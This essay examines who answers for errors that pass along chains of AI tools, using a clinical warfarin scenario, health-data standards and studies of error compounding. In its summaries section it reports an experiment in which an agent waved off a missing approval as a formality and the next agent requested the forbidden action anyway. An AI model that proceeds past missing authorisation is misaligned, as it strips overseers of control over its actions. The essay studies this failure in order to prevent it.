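# Accountability when chained AI tools pass errors to one another

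## A chain of AI tools and the question of who answers for it

AI tools increasingly take one another's output as input. A mistake in the first tool can then pass unnoticed through the next two or three and cause harm in software that a different company built and a different organisation runs. The person harmed has to ask which of the people and firms involved must explain the mistake and which must pay for it. That question is much older than AI, and philosophers and lawyers have worked on it for decades, first for governments and large organisations and later for computer systems.

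In an invented case, a patient tells a doctor, "I stopped warfarin in March." Warfarin slows blood clotting and interacts badly with many other drugs. Company A's AI scribe, which listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note, records that the patient takes warfarin. The note enters company B's record system. Company C's decision-support tool reads it and warns the doctor against a drug the patient needs. The hospital also uses company D's agent to ask insurers to approve treatment in advance, and the agent files a request based on the same note. Company E's review agent, working for the insurer, refuses the request. The patient goes without the drug. Only the scribe got a fact wrong. The warning and the refusal might both have been correct for a patient who really took warfarin.

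These tools form a chain, in which the output of one AI tool becomes the input of the next. Each transfer of data, a task or a conclusion between tools is a handoff. This chain has four handoffs, and it forks because C's tool and D's agent both draw on B's records. Company A is upstream of the others, and company E is furthest downstream. D's and E's tools are agents in the strict sense because they take actions through software (filing, refusing) as well as producing text.

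A deployer is an organisation that uses a system in its own work. This case has two, the hospital and the insurer. An integrator joins separately made tools into one working system, and could be the hospital's IT staff, company B or a contractor. Between D and E there may be no integrator, only two organisations whose software exchanges messages.

### How close the case is to practice

Scribes do make this kind of error. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that a patient in England was told they had demyelination, the nerve damage behind multiple sclerosis, after a scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination". The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a procurement test in which every vendor's scribe processed the same two simulated consultations.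 Of the 20 scribes that the province went on to approve, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented content. Two recordings are far too few to give an error rate for ordinary practice. But the vendors ran the test offline and unobserved, so they could have tried several times and submitted their best notes.

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes an error of this sort that apparently spread beyond a patient's record. A healthy Londoner in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had been to hospital with tonsillitis, but a summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a visit to a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The summary came from Annie, an AI tool that Anima Health sells to doctors' practices. The false entry presumably led to the invitation, though Nolan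 found no one who had traced the link. A nurse's question at a routine blood test brought the summary to light.

Companies are building the longer chain, from the consulting room to the insurer. In January 2026, the scribe company Abridge announced work with the health information network Availity on prior authorisation that starts from the conversation between clinician and patient (Abridge, 2026). More than 200 health systems use Abridge's scribe, and the company expected it to support over 80 million conversations in 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JPM26*. If one in a thousand of those conversations produced a faulty note, there would be over 80,000 faulty notes a year.

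### Cause, blame, accountability and liability

Someone who asks who is "responsible" for the missed treatment could mean several things, and the answers differ.

The thinnest sense of responsibility is causal. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) starts from the usual test, which counts a person's act or omission as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The scribe's false entry clearly meets this test, and so does the doctor's signature if the doctor approved the note without noticing the error. C and E are harder cases. If C's tool had given no warning, E's refusal could still have blocked the drug, and if E had approved the request, C's warning could still have put the doctor off. Each company can therefore say that the harm would have happened anyway. Thompson replies that if this excuse works for one party, it works for every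 party, and then nobody caused the harm. Thompson therefore loosens the test so that an act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. Under the looser test, C and E both count as causes.

Blame needs fault on top of cause. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, take this account from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Ignorance can excuse a person, but Thompson does not accept negligent ignorance: an executive need not have foreseen the particular slip, only that slips of that kind were likely. The Ontario results bear directly on this. After a test like that one, neither a vendor nor a buyer can easily plead that a wrong drug entry was unforeseeable. Ontario's buyers gave accuracy 4 per cent of the total score and a presence in the province 30 per cent, with no minimum mark for accuracy. That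 is a human decision, well upstream of any consultation, and a plausible place to find fault. Company E, by contrast, may have caused harm without fault, by applying a sensible rule to a false fact. (One could argue that E should have checked before refusing. How much checking a downstream company owes is a real disagreement.)

Accountability is a relation between parties. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, for whom an actor is accountable when it owes a forum an explanation, must submit to the forum's questions and judgement, and may face sanctions. The forum might be a patient, a regulator, a court or a journalist. Applying this definition requires settling who owes the account, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. An actor can be accountable without being guilty, so the hospital can owe the patient an explanation, and have to bear consequences,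 for an error that its own staff neither made nor could have seen. In the London case, a health service representative answered Nolan's questions and Anima Health did not.

Liability is the legal duty to compensate, and it can exist separately from all the rest. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if no one proves it was at fault. Cooper and colleagues favour this for harms with many contributors, arguing that it moves the cost of bad luck from the victim to whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. A party can also deserve blame but owe nothing, because a contract shields it or the courts do not recognise the harm. Legal doctrines vary a good deal on both points.

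### The problem of many hands

In 1980, Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* described the underlying difficulty as "the problem of many hands". So many officials contribute, in so many ways, to what a modern state does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and defended judging individuals one at a time, by what they caused and whether they acted freely and knowingly.

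In the 2017 essay Thompson still holds that this goes further than most people assume, but concedes that the individual shares of blame for an oil spill or a banking collapse add up to less than the damage. The warfarin case is a smaller example of the same problem. No one person did much wrong: an engineer at A chose a model, a hospital buyer picked a vendor, somebody connected C's tool to the record without asking how reliable the notes were, and a busy doctor signed.

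Philosophers who study the problem distinguish two easily confused situations: one in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, and one in which several people do, each for a different part of what happened. The warfarin case looks much more like the second, which is more hopeful because someone could in principle work out who was responsible for each part.

Thompson's own remedy is to assign "design responsibility" to particular people in advance. Their job is to watch how the organisation is built and recommend or make changes, and they are to be blamed if they neglect it. They must be independent and know the organisation well. Thompson admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by adding more. The remedy is harder to apply to a chain, because no manager has authority over companies A to E together. A hospital can set up such an office for the tools it buys, but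 it has no ready way to inspect the insurer's agent. Only a regulator, or a set of contracts signed by all five companies, could provide authority over the whole chain.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to software in her 1996 essay "Accountability in a Computerized Society". Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later restated its argument for machine learning. In software, the problem arises at four levels. A company makes a program without any one person deciding everything in it. Separate groups write the program's modules, some of which come from outside the company. The program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable or fit badly with it. The hardware can also fail in ways that are hard to tell apart from a fault in the code.

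The classic example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed. One operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages, most of them harmless, that she ignored the ones that mattered. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on any single person. The Therac-25 was a single machine, whereas in a chain of AI tools most of the trouble arises where programs interact, the third of Nissenbaum's levels, and nearly every link connects tools with different owners.

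*Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 articles on systems in which several AI agents share a clinical task. It reports that later agents may treat earlier output as certain when it is only probable, and that responsibility then spreads across developers, deployers and clinicians, with no clear way to assign fault. Eight of the 21 articles were themselves reviews, so the paper is better evidence of what scholars fear than of how often these problems occur.

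### Nissenbaum's other three barriers

Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. The warfarin case as described so far involves only many hands. The other three appear when the patient complains and the companies reply.

Company A will most likely reply that all scribes make some mistakes. This is the barrier of "bugs", in which developers present errors as a natural hazard of software that nobody in particular is responsible for. Machine learning strengthens the excuse, because a statistical model really does have an expected error rate. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with 94 per cent accuracy, whose makers can attribute every missed tumour to the expected 6 per cent of errors. The excuse has some merit. If scribes make fewer errors than clinicians writing their own notes, that is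 a good reason to use them, though Healthwatch, England's patient watchdog, says in *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) that it is still unclear whether they make more or fewer. But a lower error rate would not help the patient who missed the drug, and the rate itself results from people's choices about models, tests and when to release.

Another possible reply is that the AI did it. Nissenbaum compares this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, because the bullet is a cause but intended nothing. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think that much of this blaming now relies on the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while in moral philosophy it means the capacity to govern oneself by principles, which no current AI system has. If D's agent filed a request that no person had read,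 somebody at the hospital or at D gave it permission to do so.

The scapegoat can also be a person. Cooper and colleagues note that makers of automated systems sometimes blame the user, and the London case was roughly similar. The health service called it a "one-off case of human error" because a member of staff had spotted the false summary, got distracted and saved the wrong version. Another health service worker told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Medsker and Virmani's article on AIhub calls this position the "moral crumple zone", a phrase from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish that refers to the part of a car that takes the force of a crash.

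In the warfarin case, the doctor is in that zone. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires people who use scribes to check the notes and makes them responsible for keeping the record correct. The rule makes sense, because only the doctor and the patient heard the sentence about March, so nobody downstream could have compared the note with it. But how well a duty to check works depends on the conditions for checking. Ontario's doctors had guidance to review their notes but did not have to attest that they had done so.

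The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use licences and terms of service to disclaim responsibility for what the products do, and some refuse outside audits on grounds of trade secrecy. For the patient, this could be the most practical barrier of the four. If company A kept a recording of the consultation and would release it, the recording would show within a minute where the error began. Cooper and colleagues call tracing harms from reused AI models "an addressable technical challenge", and the same seems true here.

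### Health records as a precedent

Hospitals, doctors' practices and insurers have spent decades joining record systems built by different companies, and shared standards for health data have made the work easier, though it isn't finished. It has produced documented failures and a body of law, including US rules against information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with access to, exchange of or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires them or an exception covers them. The UK Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS patient screening invitations* (2025) describes one such failure. When some patients registered at a new practice, data that mattered for screening was entered incorrectly or not at all, which disrupted the process that passes patients' details to the national screening system. The patients heard nothing about it. Errors made at one organisation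 can therefore already surface at another. But older interfaces follow fixed rules, so a missing field causes the same trouble every time, and an engineer who finds the rule can have the system flag the gap. An AI tool interprets what it receives, and might interpret the same recording differently on a second run. A check for missing or malformed data also wouldn't have stopped company A's note, because "takes warfarin" is a valid entry in a record.

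## How meaning changes between systems

A valid entry can arrive intact and still mean something different to the system that receives it than to the system that sent it. Engineers therefore divide interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange data and use it, into levels. *Blockchain applications in electronic health records* (2026), a systematic review, defines three of them as follows: technical interoperability means that data can get from one system to another, syntactic interoperability means that both systems use the same format, and semantic interoperability means that both interpret the contents in the same way. The review adds an organisational level, which concerns whether the institutions' workflows and rules fit together.

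In *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014) use a demanding test for semantic interoperability. A system passes if it can import data from another computer without prior negotiation and its own decision support, searches and rules still work reliably. A semantic mismatch occurs when two systems interpret the same data differently.

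US hospitals can mostly exchange records, but using the data is harder. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (2026), a presentation by the US government's health IT office (ASTP/ONC), reports that about three-quarters of hospitals in 2025 could send, receive and find outside records and integrate them into their own systems. In the national survey *EHR Interoperability Experiences Reported by Family Physicians* (2025), fewer than a third of the doctors often got outside information automatically, and even those who did frequently found it hard to locate or use.

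### HL7 version 2, C-CDA and FHIR

Health Level Seven (HL7), an organisation formed in 1987, produces the main formats for health data. A hospital system sends an HL7 version 2 message when something happens, such as an admission or a finished blood test. Each line of the message is called a segment, and separator characters divide it into fields. Version 2 fixed the order and type of the fields but made many of them optional. *Deconstructing the Interoperability Stack* (Tiwari, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lists the most common fields. The header must give the message's type, time and control number, but the names of the sending application and facility are optional. A valid message can therefore omit which software produced it, which can make errors harder to trace.

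Hospitals applied the loose design of HL7 version 2 in different ways, so two organisations on the same version often could not exchange data consistently. HL7 responded with profiles, stricter versions of the standard for particular uses. A profile makes some optional fields mandatory and limits the values they can hold. Local profiles then multiplied, and some of the fragmentation came back. Tiwari and colleagues nonetheless see the loose design as the main reason version 2 spread so widely.

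C-CDA (Consolidated Clinical Document Architecture) defines whole documents, such as a discharge summary. US rules required certified record systems to produce them from 2014. Each document has text for human readers and coded entries for software, both in XML, a format that labels every piece of data with a tag. C-CDA specified the types of document, the sections each must contain and the code systems to use, but it left much open inside the sections. For example, a medication entry needed a code for the drug, but a vendor could leave the dose, timing and route empty.

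FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) breaks the record into small units called resources, such as one patient, one test result or one medication, which software requests individually over the web. The standard defines the structure of each resource and how to request it, and includes a provenance resource, which records where data came from. ASTP/ONC's *Understanding AI Standards in Health IT* describes AI tools that already read and write FHIR resources for decision support and prior authorisation, the work of companies C and D. The people who connect such tools must still choose which resources, profiles and lists of permitted codes to use. The data may also be missing even where FHIR has a place for it. *Measuring the Coverage of the HL7® FHIR® Standard in Supporting Data Acquisition* (2024) found places in FHIR for 71 to 92 per cent of the data elements that three US public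 health registries need, and warned that a given hospital may hold fewer.

### Clinical codes

A format reserves a place for the drug or the test, and a code system identifies which one it is. RxNorm covers drugs, LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements, and SNOMED CT covers clinical concepts more broadly, including diagnoses and findings. *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions* (Luu, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory result as a question and an answer. LOINC codes the question, and SNOMED CT codes the answer if it is a word rather than a number.

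Hospitals often have their own local codes, which somebody has to map to the standard ones. Nearly half of US health information organisations, which pass records between providers, do this for laboratory codes, according to a data brief from ASTP/ONC. When the local code is more precise than the standard one, mapping loses the extra detail. When the local code is vaguer, the person mapping has to choose a detail that nobody recorded. The right level of detail is especially easy to get wrong in RxNorm, which has codes both for an ingredient ("aspirin") and for a product ("aspirin 81 mg oral tablet"). D'Amore and colleagues found systems that recorded allergies as products. Taken literally, such an entry records an allergy to one strength of tablet, and a simple search for the ingredient would miss it.

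Luu and colleagues sent nine tests for a simulated patient between hospitals in Nebraska and Texas that both used Epic's record software. They compared the codes for six of the tests, and three differed. For high-sensitivity troponin, a test for heart damage, the Texas hospital used the code for the ordinary troponin test. The hospitals' instruments also gave different numbers for the same specimen. The Nebraska result was 14, where the upper limit of normal was 21, and the Texas result was 44.1, where the limit was 45. Each result was normal by its own hospital's limit, but a doctor in Nebraska who judged the Texas result by Nebraska's limit might suspect a heart attack.

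ASTP/ONC's *Quality In, Quality Out* (2024), a set of panel slides, describes a cardiovascular risk calculator that translated data incorrectly and affected up to 270,000 patients. Some went without a statin they needed, and others took one unnecessarily.

### A lost unit, a missing entry and a stopped drug

The same experiment shows why a result needs its unit. D-dimer is a blood test that helps doctors rule out clots. Nebraska reported 278.721 nanograms per millilitre, with a normal limit of 500, and Texas reported 0.368 micrograms per millilitre, with a limit of 0.50. Both hospitals correctly used the same LOINC code. A microgram is a thousand nanograms, so the Texas result equals 368 in Nebraska's units and both results are normal. Suppose that a different patient in Texas has a raised result of 0.9, and that the unit and limit are lost in transfer. A tool in Nebraska would compare 0.9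 with 500 and treat the result as normal, although it is 900 in Nebraska's units. The opposite mistake would make a normal Nebraska result look more than 550 times the limit in Texas, and somebody would probably query it. A clinician can miss the unit and limit even when the transfer works, because one view in the receiving record system hides them until the clinician hovers over the number.

A missing entry is harder to interpret than a bare number. If a document lists no penicillin allergy, the patient may have none, nobody may have asked, or the sending software may never export allergies in coded form. D'Amore and colleagues point out that the receiver cannot tell which is true. In all three cases, a tool like company C's would search for penicillin, find no match and give no warning. C-CDA has a code for "unknown", UNK, but some vendors apparently typed UNC instead.

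*Sharing EHR data of patients with rare diseases for research* (2026) gives a larger example from Germany. Hospital staff had recorded special codes for rare diseases, but in 2021 the data set that the researchers converted to FHIR did not include them, so 620 cases were missing from the FHIR data. Anyone who inferred from their absence that these patients had no rare disease would have been wrong.

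The third mismatch can put warfarin back on a patient's list even if company A's scribe makes no mistake. FHIR can represent "I stopped warfarin in March" exactly. In release 4 of the standard, a medication statement has a mandatory status, which can be "stopped", and optional dates. Suppose the scribe fills in all of this, but B's system then copies only the drug's name and dose into a simpler list. Both are correct, but without the status and dates, company C's tool treats the list as current medication and warns the doctor, as before. C-CDA has a related weakness, because a diagnosis can carry its status in more than one place. An entry can mark a problem as active and also give an end date, and the receiving software then has to pick one.

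### How common the faults are

The best-known count dates from 2013, when D'Amore and colleagues invited 107 health technology organisations to submit C-CDA documents and collected 91 from 21 products, most of them certified. They inspected one document from each product by hand, covering seven kinds of data, and recorded only the first instance of each problem within each kind. They made 615 observations, which included both errors and variations that the standard allowed. The largest group, 161, involved optional elements that some vendors included and others left out. Another 142 involved missing or misused codes, such as the code for penicillin on a drug described in the text as "codeine". Medications had more problems than any other kind of data.

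The official validator, which checks a document's structure, found no errors in ten of the 21 documents. A separate tool that checked codes and units gave an average score of 63 per cent, and its scores did not correlate with the validator's results. Several vendors said they had worked mainly to pass the validator. The documents described fictional patients and came from companies that volunteered them or had already published them, so errors in real exchange were probably worse.

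*The Impact of Electronic Health Record Interoperability on Safety and Quality* (2022), a systematic review, includes a later count by D'Amore's group. The documents had become broader and more accurate, but 346 of 401 still contained formal errors. A second tool raised about 53 alerts per document, more than half of them about missing data. The two counts used methods too different to give a rate of improvement.

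More recent figures on this scale are scarce, and US certification does little to produce them. Developers of certified systems must publish the results of testing them in real use. *Meaningfully meeting the interoperability mandate* (Handley, Farlese and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight large developers' 2022 and 2023 reports on the exchange of care summaries and found that none meaningfully showed how well the exchange worked. Most reports gave totals of messages sent or received, often without the number attempted. From 2027, developers must report measures that the regulations define.

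HL7 has since published the *Patient Information Quality Improvement (PIQI) Framework*, a method for scoring data in transit. It can flag a pregnancy code in a male patient's record, but HL7 acknowledges that it cannot determine whether a clinical statement is true, so a false entry of "takes warfarin" would presumably score well.

### What summaries leave out

AI tools often pass each other ordinary sentences, which have no mandatory fields. Suppose a doctor's note reads, "Stopped warfarin in March. Possible small stroke in May, scan pending. Restart only if haematology agrees." A tool shortens this to "Warfarin; stroke in May; under haematology." Every item in the summary comes from the note, but the patient now seems to take warfarin, the possible stroke has become certain, and the condition on restarting has been reduced to the name of a department. Words like "stopped", "possible" and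 "only if" are easy to cut because they look like minor details beside the nouns they qualify. The English scribe that shortened "null demyelination" to "demyelination" dropped a word of this kind.

Chen and Yu (2026), in *Active Neural Matter*, define when a summary has lost too much. A summary S(h) of the full history h is sufficient for a task if two histories with the same summary never need different responses. Formally, if R(h) is the correct response, then S(h₁) = S(h₂) must imply R(h₁) = R(h₂). The summary "warfarin" is insufficient for company C's tool because it could describe a patient who takes the drug or one who has stopped, and they need different warnings. It would be sufficient for a researcher counting everyone who had ever taken the drug. Whether company A can safely leave out a detail therefore depends on who reads the summary next, which company A may not know.

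Conditions have had the most direct test. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, gave AI agents simulated office tasks, such as sharing a document outside a company, in which some necessary approval was missing. A reviewing agent saw the full record and correctly identified the obstacle. A second step wrote a handoff, and a separate agent chose an action from the handoff without seeing the full policy. A complete handoff stated that work must stop, what was missing, who could supply it and what to do meanwhile. The main experiment had 1,296 runs on six model configurations. Some of its results were:

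| What the handoff did with the requirement | Requirement weakened or lost | Agent requested the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward directly | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened the text but kept fixed fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Left the missing approval to the next agent | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Shortened the text over several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |

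In one example, an agent still mentioned the missing approval in its handoff but called it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the document anyway. In a medical equivalent, the instruction "do not file until the doctor confirms the medication list" would reach company D's agent as "doctor to confirm medication list".

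The experiment shows that an agent can identify a problem correctly and the finding can still be weakened one step later. The percentages do not estimate how often deployed systems fail, because Sun and colleagues designed the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement and instructed the acting agent to trust the handoff and not to stop for mere caveats.

The attempts at repair are more useful in practice. On a set of damaged handoffs, agents requested the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent of runs. Restoring all four parts of the requirement reduced this to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6 per cent but left the handoff damaged for the next reader. In a separate comparison, adding only the label that work must stop reduced forbidden requests from 81.2 per cent to zero. Adding only a description of what was missing left them at 73.4 per cent, so an agent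 that knows about a gap may still need an explicit instruction to stop.

### Fixed fields or free text

These results favour fixed fields, at least for information that should stop the next tool from acting. The name of the responsible authority was lost in 22 per cent of runs when shortening kept the fields, compared with 89 per cent when shortening took place over several stages. The two procedures also differed in other ways, so the gap cannot be attributed to the fields alone. Software can also easily detect an empty field, but a fluent paragraph gives no sign that a clause is missing.

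But much medical information does not fit the existing fields. In *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange* (2026), eight organisations reported on the fields they considered important for a patient summary. They held 46 per cent of these as structured data and 26 per cent as free text, and lacked the remaining 28 per cent. A chain that passed on only structured data would lose the free text, which might include the reason a patient stopped a drug.

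Supporters of language models reasonably argue that a rigid interface fails on any variation its programmers did not foresee, while a model can usually work out what the sender meant. D'Amore and colleagues found 12 ways of writing a telephone number, and some products expressed "every day" in hours and others in days. A person can read all of these easily, and a current language model should too. It could also notice that "codeine" and the code for penicillin disagree. Conversion without language models is also error-prone. When the German researchers mapped diagnoses to FHIR, the mapping created new gaps that they had to fix. *Assessing the harmonization of structured electronic health record data to reference terminologies* (2024) examined common drug and laboratory codes at three US data partners and found mapping errors, overly specific codes and records with "null" codes.

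The argument is strongest where the missing information can be recovered from elsewhere in the message. If the D-dimer result of 0.368 loses its unit but keeps its normal range of 0.00 to 0.50, a model can infer micrograms with some confidence, but it can infer nothing from an empty allergy list. In 2014, D'Amore and colleagues already expected intelligent software to handle variations in format, but warned that even the best engineering could not reliably supply missing data or settle contradictions. Better models can recover more, but only what the surrounding text allows them to infer. A model can notice the contradiction between codeine and penicillin, but someone still has to find out which drug the patient takes.

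A model might also fill a missing field with a plausible value, where an older interface would have rejected the message or left the field blank. The next tool would have no way to distinguish that value from one a doctor entered. A model could do this and still have a high average score for converting notes into FHIR or codes, because most entries in most notes are easy. A better test of safety would remove known facts from real documents and count how often the model invented a value and how often it marked the value as missing.

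A reasonable compromise is to send stop instructions, status, dates and units in fixed fields, with the original wording alongside. C-CDA has paired text with coded entries from the start, but this introduces a new kind of fault, in which the two are linked incorrectly. Such faults made up 45 of the 615 observations in the 2014 count. In one example, the coded entry recorded a patient's cough as an allergic reaction, but the aspirin that caused it appeared only in the text.

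## How errors shrink or grow along a chain

Company A's false warfarin entry passed through four handoffs and nobody corrected it. How likely this was depends on how often a tool adds an error to correct input and how often it corrects wrong input. The usual shortcut is to multiply the tools' accuracies together, which leaves out corrections.

### The product rule

Suppose one tool is right with probability p₁ and the next with probability p₂. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other, both are right with probability p₁ × p₂. For n independent tools that are each right with probability p, the probability that all are right is pⁿ, so ten tools that are each 95 per cent accurate would all be right about 60 per cent of the time.

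In 2026, the healthcare AI specialist Claire Hast described how a mammogram might pass through a chain of tools. An imaging device takes the pictures, with a sensitivity of 85 to 90 per cent. An AI tool writes clinical notes, with an accuracy of 70 to 95 per cent. A record system stores the notes, and a diagnostic AI with 97 per cent sensitivity reads the pictures alongside them. Yun's *From 97% Model Accuracy to 74% Clinical Reliability* multiplies figures for three of these stages, 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97, to get about 0.74. Axios reported the analysis as a sign that tools tested alone become less reliable together. Yun calls the calculation an illustrative heuristic. It leaves out the record system, and other values from Hast's ranges would give results from 0.58 to 0.83.

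Yun lists the main assumptions: the errors are independent, the percentages share a denominator, and errors multiply. The rule also assumes that later tools don't correct earlier errors. The denominators are the most obvious problem. Suppose ten of 1,000 women screened have cancer. The diagnostic tool's sensitivity is the share of those ten whose cancer it detects, while the accuracy of the notes concerns all 1,000 women. The product, 0.74, is not a share of either group. A wrong note also matters only if the diagnostic tool uses the wrong detail, so a false entry about a knee operation would probably change nothing. The 97 per cent presumably came from tests on pictures from ordinary machines, so it would already include some of the imaging device's limitations.

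Software tasks allow a fairer test, because the same grader can mark each task alone and in a chain. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models such tasks singly and in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9 per cent of single tasks, so the product rule predicts it would complete about 35 per cent of the 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7 per cent. Across all the models, on the nine long chains left after screening, the rule predicted 41.4 per cent and the models achieved 74.4 per cent.

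Part of this gap comes from the grading, because a chain's result depended on its last task and the earlier tasks that later work relied on, whereas the product rule counts every task. The rest is probably because errors cluster in some cases. Suppose a tool never fails on the easy half of its cases and gets each step right 90 per cent of the time on the hard half. Its average accuracy per step is 95 per cent, so the product rule gives a success rate of 36 per cent over 20 steps. The true rate is 56 per cent, because all the easy cases succeed, along with 12 per cent of the hard ones.

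A similar pattern appears when models repeatedly rewrite a document, which is closer to what happens to a clinical note. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked models to make an edit and then reverse it, ten times over, so that a perfect model would end with the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro's document scored 96.8 per cent for similarity to the original after one round trip and 80.9 per cent after ten, where the product rule predicts 72. Claude 4.6 Opus finished at 73.1 per cent, where the rule predicts 55. The models probably weren't repairing earlier errors, since each step was a fresh session in which the model saw only the current version. More likely, the parts of each document that were easiest to corrupt were corrupted early. The three best models still lost a quarter of the content on average.

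The product rule can also be too optimistic. Qwen3 30B, one of ten models covered in *Beyond pass@1* (2026), passed 75.8 per cent of short tasks. The product rule therefore predicts 33 per cent on tasks about four times as long, but the model passed only 22.2 per cent. The paper attributes the gap to agents' tendency to persist in an error. That can't fully explain it, because the product rule already counts a run as failed after one unrepaired error. The later work must also have been harder for runs that were still on track, or some early flaws must have been too small to make a short task fail. A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and describes outcomes that tend to be either fine or disastrous.

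### A model with repair

A slightly richer model keeps track of both damage and repair. Let c(k) be the chance that the work is correct after step k. Let a be the chance that a step keeps correct input correct, and r the chance that it repairs wrong input. Then:

c(k) = a·c(k−1) + r·(1 − c(k−1))

The first term covers work that arrived correct and stayed correct, and the second covers work that arrived wrong and was corrected. If r is zero, the formula reduces to the product rule. The table starts with correct input and sets a to 0.95.

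| Steps | No repair (r = 0) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.908 | 0.928 |
| 5 | 0.774 | 0.815 | 0.911 |
| 20 | 0.358 | 0.680 | 0.909 |

If no tool repairs errors, the chance of a correct result falls towards zero as the chain gets longer. If each tool repairs a share r of the errors it receives and keeps a correct input correct with probability a, the chance levels off at r/(1 − a + r). When a is 0.95, that limit is 0.909 for r = 0.5 and 0.667 for r = 0.1. A chain of 20 tools that repair half of the errors they receive is therefore much more reliable than a chain of five that repair none.

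*The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) sets out the same model in terms of errors and derives that an extra step helps only if it repairs more work than it spoils. This is hard when the input is already good. Suppose that 95 of 100 notes are correct and the next tool spoils 5 per cent of the correct ones, or 4.75 notes on average. Only five notes are wrong, so the tool would have to repair 95 per cent of them to keep the number of errors from rising. A tool that rewrites mostly correct notes will usually make them worse unless it almost never introduces errors.

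The model treats work as either right or wrong and keeps a and r the same at every step. In practice, r depends heavily on the kind of error. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) gives errors of form and errors of meaning separate recovery rates, because software rejects a badly formed request but runs a well-formed one with the wrong content. "Takes warfarin" is an error of meaning, and Company C's tool has no chance of repairing it (r = 0) unless the record holds contrary evidence, such as a letter from the clinic that stopped the drug.

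### How often agents repair what they receive

Current agents seem poor at repairing errors. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), six agents that operate ordinary computer programs resumed their own failed runs at various points after the original mistake. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered completely in at most 7.7 per cent of cases, and none of the three open-source agents exceeded 6.4 per cent. These rates are lower than the r of 0.1 in the table, but they come only from runs that had already failed, so they leave out errors the agents fixed along the way.

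Noticing an inherited error helped only slightly. The agents passed the final check in 15.6 per cent of runs in which they recognised the error and 12.2 per cent of runs in which they did not. They often identified the problem but left the damaged material alone or repaired only some of its effects. An agent that works well from a clean start can also miss inherited errors. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9 per cent of a separate set of tasks within three attempts but recognised no more than 18.5 per cent of its inherited errors. A buyer who knows a tool's accuracy on correct input (a) may therefore know very little about r.

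*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in 95 failed runs by six systems of cooperating agents. In 72 per cent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the error. Claude annotated the runs, and the sample again excludes runs in which agents recovered from an error, so the results are better evidence of how repair fails than of how often it fails.

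Errors may also become harder to recognise as they pass along the chain. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company accounts, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They inserted 346 false figures after the first stage. In one example, they changed Boeing's cost of sales from the true $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The second agent used the false figure to calculate an 8.3 per cent increase, the third attributed the increase to supply problems, and the reviewer, who had no access to the accounts, approved the report. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, detected 72.0 per cent of the false figures at the first stage and 50.9 per cent at the last.

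Some of that fall may have happened simply because later agents left figures out. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain with another model and no checks, 96.8 per cent of the false figures were present at the first stage and 60.7 per cent in the final report. A medical chain could lose evidence in a similar way. A doctor might question "takes warfarin" in a medication list, but would have much less to question in a refusal that says only "contraindicated with current treatment".

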